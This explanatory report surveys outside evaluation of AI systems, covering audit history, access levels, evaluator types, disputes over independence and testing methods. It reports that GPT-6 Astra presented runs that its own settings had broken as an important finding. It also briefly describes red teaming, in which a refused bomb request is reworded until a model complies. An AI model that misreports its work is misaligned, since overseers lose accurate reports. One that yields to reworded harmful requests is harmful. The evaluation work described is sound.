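# Independent evaluation of AI systems without the developer's permission: who does it, what access it lacks and who pays for it

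## What outside evaluation is and why it exists

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon had not ordered or agreed to the test, and it disputed the result, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy recount in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021).

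Outside evaluation is the assessment of an AI system by people who are not authorised, chosen or paid by its developer, the company that builds the system and controls access to it. Academics, journalists and campaign groups do much of this work. They nearly always study deployed systems, those already used by the public, businesses or public bodies, because they cannot get access to unreleased ones.

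In a cooperative evaluation, an outside body tests a system using access the developer has agreed to give, usually with conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with privileges close to an employee's. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared. They add that the leading developers still largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns.

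Outside evaluators are not automatically independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep the work going. A researcher whose account the developer can close at any time only partly meets this standard.

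### Third parties who are not external

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification of audits, which is based on who does the work. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract tests the product or pays someone to do so. For example, a city buying face recognition for its police might have it tested for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the work, usually against existing standards. For example, Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

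Raji and colleagues separately distinguish internal oversight, done by people with a direct employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, done by people with no such tie. Business for Social Responsibility was a separate organisation, so it was a third party by convention, but its work was not external because Facebook had engaged it.

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) counts the developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for bodies that have no contract with the developer. Other papers can therefore differ from it on whether the same consultancy is a second or third party.

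| Who tests the system | Convention in Raji and colleagues | Label in Hartmann and colleagues | Internal or external | Outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | Internal | No |
| A city that is buying the system | Second party | Not covered | Internal | No |
| A consultant whom the developer hires | Often called third party | Second party | Internal | No |
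| A regulator acting on its own authority | Third party | Third party | External | Yes, if the developer has no say |
| A newspaper or university with no contract | Third-party oversight, but by convention not an "audit" | Third party | External | Yes |

The term "third-party audit" now has legal weight because Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo one every year from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may differ only in name from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and the findings have few consequences.

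### What a tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. A reporter who asks a chatbot the same medical question twice, once as a man and once as a woman, has this kind of access.

White-box access lets a tester examine the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity as it processes an input. The tester can, for instance, train a copy a little further to see whether a harmful ability that had seemed absent appears.

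Outside-the-box information covers how the developer built the system and how people use it, such as training data, internal test results and usage logs. An evaluator who learns that a hiring model was trained on the records of a firm with few female employees knows, before sending any input, to test for bias against women.

Outside evaluators seldom get more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues think this is too little for a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit. Some evaluators use the product on a screen like everybody else. Others pay for an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send inputs and receive outputs, so a script can put 10,000 invented CVs to a model overnight.

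Either way, they usually have to accept terms of service, the contract that lets the developer close accounts or sue when a user breaks its rules. Such contracts often forbid, for example, automatically downloading pages that anyone may read. Much outside testing is red teaming, in which the tester acts as an attacker and looks for inputs that make the system misbehave. A tester might reword a refused request for bomb-making instructions until the model complies.

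### From housing tests to platform tests

The method comes from campaigns against racial discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues write that American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so they worked with researchers to collect evidence and tried to persuade people with it. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development spent $1 million testing rental and estate agents nationwide for racial discrimination. *Housing Discrimination*, an account of that test, traces it to seven years of smaller audits by local volunteers.

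*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979), HUD's own report, describes the procedure. In each of 40 metropolitan areas, supervisors paired white testers with Black testers of the same sex and of similar age, appearance, income and family size. The testers studied a 37-page manual, had six hours of training and made practice visits. The organisers drew agencies at random from newspaper advertisements. Both members of a pair went to the same agency, one after the other, and asked for the same size of flat and, if there was none, the same second choice. Each then drove out of the agent's sight and filled in a report form without conferring with the other. Because the two were alike in every other relevant respect, HUD's analysts attributed any systematic difference in treatment to race. Researchers call this a matched-pair test, in which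 the inputs differ in only one feature and the tester compares the outputs.

Some differences in treatment arise by chance, so audits have to count the cases that favour each tester. Rental agents volunteered more flats to the white tester in 42% of audits and more to the Black tester in 18%, a net gap of 24 points. On HUD's main index, which measured whether housing was available, discrimination was 27% in renting and 15% in sales, across 3,264 audits. If 27% of rental agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four of them has a 72% chance of meeting discrimination at least once (1 − 0.73⁴). For a buyer the figure is 48%. The results for single cities were much less precise. In one area the measured level was 30%, but the true level could have been anywhere from 3% to 57%.

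Later researchers sent written applications instead of visitors. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four CVs each, varying the names, and the CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. Latanya Sweeney applied the same idea to software in 2013. Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name was Black-sounding, according to a lecture from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania.

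In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed that researchers test online platforms much as HUD had tested agents. The paper opens with SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was why it had built the system, and in 1984 the regulator ordered operators of such systems to disclose their ranking rules to anyone who asked.

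Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. No programmer writes an explicit instruction to discriminate, and the behaviour of a ranking system depends on its data as much as on its code, so the practical course is to give it inputs and watch. They sketched five designs:

- reading the code;
- surveying ordinary users about what they see;
- sending automated requests for pages, known as scraping;
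- running accounts that pretend to belong to ordinary users (a posed-user test, or sock-puppet audit);
- recruiting real people to carry out set tasks.

They preferred recruited people, mainly because US computer crime law threatened the automated designs.

Sandvig and colleagues also expected powerful, organised opposition from the companies under test, "particularly so from the guilty". HUD had not faced this problem, because it wanted a rate across many agents and cared little about any one of them, whereas a test of Google's search engine unavoidably singles out Google.

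### Testing without telling the subject

A letting agent who recognises a tester can behave well during the test. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner wards during inspection periods, and another in which unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care. Evasion is even easier with software. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test inputs can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Evaluators therefore need privacy from developers, just as developers need it from evaluators, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that existing access schemes rarely provide this mutual privacy.

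Research ethics normally requires the subject's consent, which audit studies do without. Sandvig and colleagues openly acknowledge that these studies also waste innocent people's time and usually aim to show that some of their subjects are immoral or even criminal. They defend the practice by citing the Belmont Report, the basic statement of US research ethics, under which researchers weigh risks against benefits. They argue that researchers may go without consent if the knowledge matters enough to society.

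That defence does not cover studies of trivial questions. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University sent New York restaurants a made-up complaint of food poisoning to study customer service. The dean called the study an egregious error, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. A test of software is easier to defend because it doesn't waste workers' time, though large numbers of fake accounts could distort a service for its real users.

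### The case for outsiders

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI developers need outside evaluation, even if they assess themselves carefully, for the same reason that companies do not audit their own accounts and drug firms do not approve their own drugs. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, models that later became central to its product plans.

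Hiring an auditor does not remove the conflict of interest. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Cathy O'Neil, founder of the audit firm ORCAA, says the most common reason she fails to get a job is that the company's lawyers fear she will find a problem the company cannot fix, and that it will then lose "plausible deniability". An auditor who depends on such clients for income has a reason to be lenient, and evidence from other industries suggests that many are.

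One client that did hire ORCAA was HireVue, which sells software that scores job interviews. After critics publicly called the scoring biased, HireVue's chief data scientist announced the audit's result in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021). She called the firms HireVue had hired "third party auditors" and quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA had examined the documentation of a single assessment and interviewed staff and others with a stake in it, but had not analysed the data or the models. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* notes that readers had to sign a legal agreement to open the eight-page report.

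HireVue told The Markup that it had been open to any kind of audit, that ORCAA had wanted the narrow focus, that it had not limited access, and that it had specified the scenario in its announcement. These claims may all be true, but HireVue also called the assessment "representative" in that announcement. According to Brookings, the audit itself noted that it was not representative of HireVue's models. O'Neil said she could not comment.

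Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with computer games, allowed a much more thorough examination in the summer of 2020, when researchers at Northeastern University reviewed its source code and data. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, sets out the terms in full. Pymetrics paid the university with a grant, in full, before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers hid their test methods from the company, gave it 30 days to fix any problem before they spoke publicly, and kept the right to publish unfavorable results.

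They found that the code did enforce the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the group with the lowest pass rate must pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. But they had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of that rule, and not to test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. They also did not examine whether the games measure fitness for a job, which they felt unable to judge as computer scientists.

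Raji and colleagues argue that letting Pymetrics help frame the questions compromised the auditors' independence. That criticism is fair for the questions left out, but access to the code let the researchers investigate the questions they did ask more deeply than any outsider could have. Arrangements with far fewer protections have been common. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many supposedly external assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

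The people whom a system harms are often not its customers. Employers buy hiring software, for example, but its scores affect applicants. Raji and colleagues observe that companies that make policing tools naturally put the needs of police users first, although residents of the neighbourhoods being watched may want something different. An outside evaluator can start from the residents' complaint. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems, adds that there are far more potential evaluators outside the companies than inside them, and that these outsiders can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

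### The developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about outside evaluation. Sandvig and colleagues concede that publishing how a ranking system works can help spammers more than it helps the public, and Reddit kept one part of its otherwise public code secret for that reason. Deep access to a proprietary model also creates a security risk. Source code and training methods are valuable trade secrets, and Pymetrics opened its code only under a promise of confidentiality. Outside evaluation can also compromise privacy, because a browser add-on that records what a volunteer sees on a social network can record posts by friends who did not volunteer.

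These concerns are much stronger reasons to withhold code, weights or other people's data than to stop someone from sending ordinary inputs to a publicly sold product and publishing the outputs. Red teaming is the exception, because others can copy a published method for defeating a safeguard the same day.

Black-box testers are easier to accuse of misunderstanding the product, as Amazon accused the ACLU of doing. Amazon recommended accepting a facial recognition match only at 99% confidence for public safety work, but the ACLU had accepted matches at 80%. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, so customers were likely to use it. Vecchione and colleagues think audits are most useful when they measure actual use, and cite research showing that police departments have fed facial recognition systems sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes.

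The 28 false matches are good evidence of how the product performed with the default setting Amazon shipped, but they don't show its error rate at a 99% confidence threshold. How much they matter depends on how many police forces had changed the setting, which a tester who sees only outputs cannot find out.

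## Who carries out outside evaluations

The ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition software while campaigning against police use of the technology. Most other outside evaluators also have a profession or cause that shapes what they look at and what they can find.

University researchers publish the most detailed tests. They have salaries, students and peer reviewers, and can spend a year on one question, but the product may have changed by the time a journal publishes their results. Journalists work faster and often have sources inside the companies. TechSpot reported that the Wall Street Journal's 2025 investigation of sexual role-play by Meta's chatbots combined months of testing with interviews of people who knew Meta's internal operations. Such interviews are one of the few ways an outsider can get outside-the-box information.

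Campaign groups usually start from a complaint by the people they represent, and some have lawyers who can take the result to court. Readers know these groups' position in advance, so the groups have even more reason than academics to publish their prompts and settings.

Consumer and child-safety raters test AI products and publish ratings that parents can use. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, rated Meta AI partly by using test accounts for teenagers. When a tester on one account asked whether to eat a flower that looked delicious, the chatbot agreed. The group also lobbies. In US Senate testimony for the group, Torney (2025) argued that chatbots that constantly validate their users' emotions are especially risky for teenagers.

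Independent benchmarking groups, such as the firm Artificial Analysis, put the same questions to many models, so readers can compare products that a reporter would test one at a time. Unpaid individuals also find problems, because millions of people use these products and a few notice something odd. Twitter users, for example, spotted bias in the tool that cropped photographs on the site. In 2021 the company released the code and offered cash prizes to anyone who could demonstrate further harm, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini.

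Some government watchdogs test covertly. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sometimes pose as members of the public. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also count the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a third-party auditor, but developers submit their face recognition software to it voluntarily, so those tests are cooperative.

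| Evaluator | Usual method | Usual source of money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Automated queries and posed-user tests | Salaries and research grants | Latanya Sweeney's test of Google's advertisements |
| Investigative journalists | Hands-on testing plus interviews | Subscriptions, advertising or donations | The Wall Street Journal on Meta's chatbots |
| Campaign groups | Demonstrations of a harm they campaign against | Donations and foundation grants | The ACLU on Amazon's face recognition |
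| Consumer and child-safety raters | Test accounts, then a published rating | Donations, grants and licensing fees | Common Sense Media on Meta AI |
| Independent benchmarking groups | Fixed sets of questions sent through an API | Grants or subscriptions | Artificial Analysis |
| Unpaid individuals | Ordinary use and informal experiments | Their own time, occasionally a prize | Twitter users on photograph cropping |
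| Government watchdogs | Invented identities | Taxes | The GAO |

### From price tests to chatbots

In 2012 Mikians and colleagues used simulated shoppers to check whether websites charged different customers different prices. Their study is the earliest audit in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of the published literature. In 2013 Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found that five of the top ten results were sexualised or pornographic. In 2015 Datta and colleagues tested Google's advertising system with simulated users and found that the male users were more likely to see advertisements for high-paying jobs.

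From 2016, researchers turned to systems that the police and courts use. ProPublica analysed a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and in 2018 the *Gender Shades* study compared how well commercial software classified the faces of different groups. In 2019, Matthews and colleagues obtained the code of New York City's forensic DNA software. They found that a change described as minor had made the software discard a lot of data, and that its results had become less accurate.

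Social media platforms were drawing more attention by then. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a later literature review, dates the first audits of recommendation systems to 2017 and finds that tests of YouTube became more common in 2020. Audits of Google News, Facebook's feed and Apple News mostly found no "echo chamber" effect, although many critics had warned that personalised feeds would trap users among opinions they agreed with. Publishing these results counts in the evaluators' favour, because people determined to embarrass a company would have had little reason to do so.

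Audits of generative AI began to appear in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an early one, Bloomberg reporters asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in various jobs and got mostly lighter-skinned people for the well-paid ones. Urman and colleagues count 13 academic audits of generative AI by the end of 2024. They think the true number is higher, since people who test chatbots often don't call their work algorithm auditing.

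Child safety became a major subject of outside evaluations in 2025. The Wall Street Journal and Common Sense Media examined it, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT while posing as 13-year-olds. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, ran multi-step attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. It tested both the consumer apps and the models inside them, and sorted the harms by the categories in a Canadian bill on social media safety.

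### What the published audits cover

The two literature reviews are the best sources on what outside evaluators study, but both leave out journalism and so miss much of the most influential work.

| | Bandy | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Audits reviewed | 62, from 2012 to 2020 | 176, from 2012 to 2024 |
| Systems included | Any in public use, including those of police and courts | Only online platforms that people can use directly |
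| Automated queries without a simulated user | 30 | 87 |
| Simulated users | 12 | 48 |
| Recruited people | 16 | 32 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 1 |
| Most-tested targets | Google (30), Facebook (8) | Google Search (67), YouTube (31) |

The field has grown quickly. Bandy found one audit from 2012 and 22 from 2019, while Urman and colleagues found more than 30 from each of 2023 and 2024.

Bandy sorted the audits by the kind of harm they looked for. Twenty-nine looked for distortion, such as a search engine that favours one party's news or spreads false information. Another 21 looked for discrimination, seven for errors of classification, and five for the exploitation of personal data or other people's content. Bandy did most of the sorting alone. When a second person independently sorted 12 of the papers, the two agreed only moderately. After revising the categories, they agreed fully on another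 12.

Google is an obvious target for audits because so many people depend on it, and an easy one because anyone can run a search without an account. Bandy suggests that the legal risk of scraping social networks partly explains why researchers had studied Twitter, Instagram and LinkedIn so little. By the end of 2024, ChatGPT had featured in seven academic audits and TikTok in five.

Urman and colleagues found that 100 of the 176 audits used data from the United States, followed by Germany with 24. Ease of access does not explain this concentration, since a researcher in Nairobi can query most of the audited platforms as readily as one in New York. English was the language of 132 audits and Mandarin of five, and none dealt with Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. The only audited platforms from outside the Western democracies were Baidu, Douyin, Alibaba and Yandex. Urman and colleagues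 searched for papers in English, which could exaggerate the imbalance, but extra searches in six other languages found no further empirical audits.

The researchers are also concentrated in the same places. Those at American institutions contributed to 96 of the audits, and Swiss researchers contributed to 15, none of which was about Switzerland.

An audit conducted only in English may miss how a chatbot answers in other languages. In May 2026, scholars at American universities published a study in *Nature* for which they questioned chatbots in several languages. According to the Associated Press, in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT told the researchers in English that people don't generally consider China a democracy, but in Chinese it said that whether China is one depends on how you define democracy.

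Coverage of social groups is limited too. Of the 46 audits that examined how a system treated particular groups, 38 covered gender, and 32 of those used only two categories, men and women. Seventeen audits covered race, 17 age, three religion and three sexuality. Eleven of the 17 audits of race were solely about the United States, whose racial categories don't fit Brazil or India well.

Price discrimination, the subject of the first audits, has attracted little attention in recent years. Few researchers repeat earlier tests, although Bandy points out that companies update their systems so often that findings soon go out of date. The largest gap is probably in systems the public never sees, such as the software of an insurer or a benefits office. Urman and colleagues excluded these from their count, and the usual methods hardly work on them because an outsider has nowhere to type a question.

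### What auditors report about their work

For their 2022 survey, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. They received 152 responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and 11 described themselves as third-party auditors, which in this survey means they had no contract with the company they audited. Ninety of the 152 worked in the United States.

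Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, and 89% agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems without public pressure. Among those who had done audits, 80% had recommended changes that were never made. They ranked companies' unwillingness to take part and the cost of the work as their biggest obstacles.

Half of the third-party auditors lacked access to data or technical details they needed, a problem no in-house auditor reported. Half said they always published their results, whereas confidentiality agreements kept many hired auditors from publishing theirs. Only 38% of third-party auditors rejected the idea that an audit for bias can look at outcomes and ignore the code, compared with 74% of all respondents. Perhaps auditors who never see the code have learned to work without it. At most 11 third-party auditors answered each question, so one or two different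 answers would have changed their percentages noticeably.

The survey also asked who the best auditors were. Respondents tended to name people who publish their methods and results, including Cathy O'Neil (nine mentions) and the group of Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Raji (six). Two members of that group wrote the survey and helped choose who received it, so the answers are weak evidence about auditors' reputations.

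The survey predates ChatGPT. For a newer study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 auditing tools. They found plenty of software for measuring how a system performs, but much less for discovering harms or pressing a company to fix them. An outsider with no access to internal incident reports has to do both.

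### Where independence becomes doubtful

People in the field argue about who counts as independent. When Pymetrics marketed the Northeastern University review of its hiring software as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter, because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees had co-authored it. Two cases from 2026 are harder to classify.

The first is a series of tests Meta ran on its competitors' chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises an investigation by WIRED. Hundreds of contractors created accounts for invented under-18s on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. They sent messages about suicide, eating disorders, drugs and sex, and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy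 pills. One round, which ended in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still running in April 2026.

Meta's work was an outside evaluation by this report's definition, because OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had not agreed to the tests, chosen the testers or paid them. Meta called the work responsible and standard in the industry, and said it does not train its own models on such comparisons. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said it falls in a "governance gray zone" where companies can pass off anticompetitive behaviour as safety work.

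Chowdhury also objected to the fake child accounts, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate used a similar disguise on ChatGPT. The more important differences are that Meta competes with the companies it tested and kept the results to itself. Meta sent 45,000 prompts, but parents learned nothing about whether the chatbots were safe for their children. If Meta had published the results, along with its own chatbot's answers to the same prompts, they would have been useful evidence despite the conflict of interest. Without publication, the project was closer to market research. Readers of an outside evaluation therefore need to know what the tester stands to gain.

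The second case is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board took its first cases in October 2020, according to its *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. In July 2026 the Board published its first evaluation of AI models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Its researchers tested ten models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others through ordinary commercial services, and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as to refuse to criticise permissive ones.

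The Board calls itself independent, while the Associated Press calls it "quasi-independent". Meta has paid for it from the start, committing $130 million in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Carozza explains in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money goes into a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The trust protects money the Board already has, but Meta still decides on future payments. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028.

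The study was an outside evaluation of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers, although their competitor Meta funds the Board. Because of that funding, it was at best partly an outside evaluation of Meta's own models. The Board did include Meta's models in the test, published its methods and warned that it had used too few prompts to support firm conclusions about any one model. This makes the study much easier to trust than Meta's private spreadsheets.

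The Board may also have an interest in the other companies' goodwill. Quartz (2026) reports that the Board has sought work with AI companies, though Meta has not moved the idea forward. If Meta stops paying, the developers whose models the Board has just criticised could become its clients.

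## Sending test inputs and posing as users

Most outside evaluators get their evidence by sending inputs to a product and recording the outputs. They choose a claim to test, write the inputs, send them, grade the outputs and compare the grades with something else. A mistake at any step can spoil the result, and companies that dislike a result usually criticize one of these steps.

### From a claim to a comparison

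A claim is testable if it could be shown to be false. "This chatbot is safe for teenagers" is too vague to test because nobody has specified how often the chatbot can fail and still count as safe. A tester can check "Parents get an alert when their child discusses suicide" by linking a parent's account to a teenager's, sending messages about suicide from the teenager's account and waiting for the alert. Companies' advertising is a good source of testable claims, though testers sometimes check a promise that differs slightly from the one the company made.

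Test inputs should resemble what the users in question would type. If a tester pushes hard for a bad answer and gets one, that mainly shows the model can be pushed into it. A model may also have learned the answers to well-known questions in training. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs the same sets of questions on many models, warns that this could inflate scores. It is particularly worried about MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems that may overlap with material many developers train on.

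A tester must choose between an API and an ordinary account. Over an API, the tester controls the settings. Epoch, for example, leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) empty and keeps each developer's default level of randomness. A consumer app comes with the company's own instructions and filters, and sometimes a memory of earlier chats, so a result from the API may not hold for the app.

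Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch's average was 55%, give or take three points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot confirm this because testers often do not publish theirs. If settings alone can change a score by ten points, small differences between rival products' scores are weak evidence that one is better.

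Grading is easiest when each question has one right answer, but even then the rules affect the score. Epoch gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. Because of this rule, a model called Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, a science test where random guessing would get 25%.

Someone has to grade open-ended outputs, and a grader who wants the product to fail can count a borderline answer as harmful. Testers can guard against this by writing the grading rules before they read any outputs, having a second person grade a sample without knowing which product it came from, and publishing the outputs.

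Finally, a failure rate needs a point of comparison. Depending on the claim, that could be the rate for another group of people, a rival product, an earlier version, a human doing the same job or a search engine. People who test whether chatbots give out dangerous information often leave out the search engine, although a chatbot adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can find in a minute.

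### Inputs with known answers

In the classic example, *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ in 2017. The software guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Such software did well on average, but the standard sets of test faces were mostly of lighter-skinned people (about 80% in one and 86% in another), so it could do well even if it made many mistakes on darker-skinned people.

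Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had a relatively high share of women. They recorded each politician's sex from the name, title and photograph. A dermatologist decided the final skin type labels, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker", then sent every portrait to all three services and published the results in 2018.

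| Error rate | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

Microsoft's software had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but it made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and got about one in five darker-skinned women wrong. A customer who saw only the overall figure would not have known about this difference. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50% on this task, and the IBM and Face++ error rates for darker-skinned women were closer to that than to their own rates for lighter-skinned men.

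Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the pattern arose because the African portraits were worse photographs. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which include both lighter and darker faces, and found the same pattern. Running few repeat tests was not a serious problem, because this sort of software normally gives the same answer to the same picture.

IBM replied that it was about to release a more accurate version. The study's figures would not apply to that version, but IBM's reply did not dispute them. The study may well understate errors on ordinary snapshots, because politicians' portraits are well lit and face the camera. It also did not test the separate task of matching a face to a mugshot, which the ACLU used in its test of Amazon's software.

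To see how well AI could do real jobs, Epoch's staff gave models tasks from their own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

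Epoch graded the models' work against the checklist it would use for an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier items on the checklist. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

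In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

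Somebody has to read the work. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked only whether the report was complete and clearly written could have passed it. Using another model as the judge would also have been risky, because in November the models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

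Epoch's results also call for caution. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a failure could be due to bad luck rather than weak ability. The standard reflects one organisation's judgement, and Epoch's employees have a personal stake in whether AI can replace them. Before October, Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. That is sensible if the aim is to follow progress on unsolved tasks, but it makes the finding that "no model met the standard on any task" less striking. None of this explains the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, since the same graders assessed both.

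Epoch seems to have needed no special access. Both leading models were sold to the public, and Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes its evaluation programme as covering publicly available models. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote there that the organisation was considering testing unreleased models but feared that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

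Epoch does have developers as clients. OpenAI commissioned its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Epoch admits that it told contributors about this funding only if they asked. It also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025 and further work for OpenAI in 2026. The November tests still look like outside evaluation, but one of the models tested came from a client.

### Changing one feature at a time

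A matched-pair test can find unequal treatment even where there is no right answer. For the 2013 study of arrest advertisements, Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried advertisements supplied by Google. She chose first names much more common among either Black or white Americans. Instant Checkmate, which sold access to public records, advertised on searches for many of the full names. Some of its advertisements suggested that the person had an arrest record, while others just offered information.

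On the Reuters site, 60% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for Black-sounding names mentioned an arrest, compared with 48% for white-sounding names. The gap is 12 percentage points, and the widely quoted figure of 25% is the relative difference. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name, so arrest records did not explain the difference.

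Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. Both replies could be true, because Google's system learned which wording people clicked on and showed it more often, so users' own prejudice might have produced the pattern. The companies were denying an intention, which doesn't contradict the outcome Sweeney had measured. A better objection is that first names also suggest class and age, so two names seldom differ only in the race they suggest.

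In July 2026 the Oversight Board used a similar design to test political speech, changing which government the user wanted to criticise. According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, the Board wrote seven requests, for things such as a critical pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest, and put them to the ten models in English, as a user in Australia. The targets included authorities in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, where people may criticise them freely, and in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law restricts or punishes such criticism.

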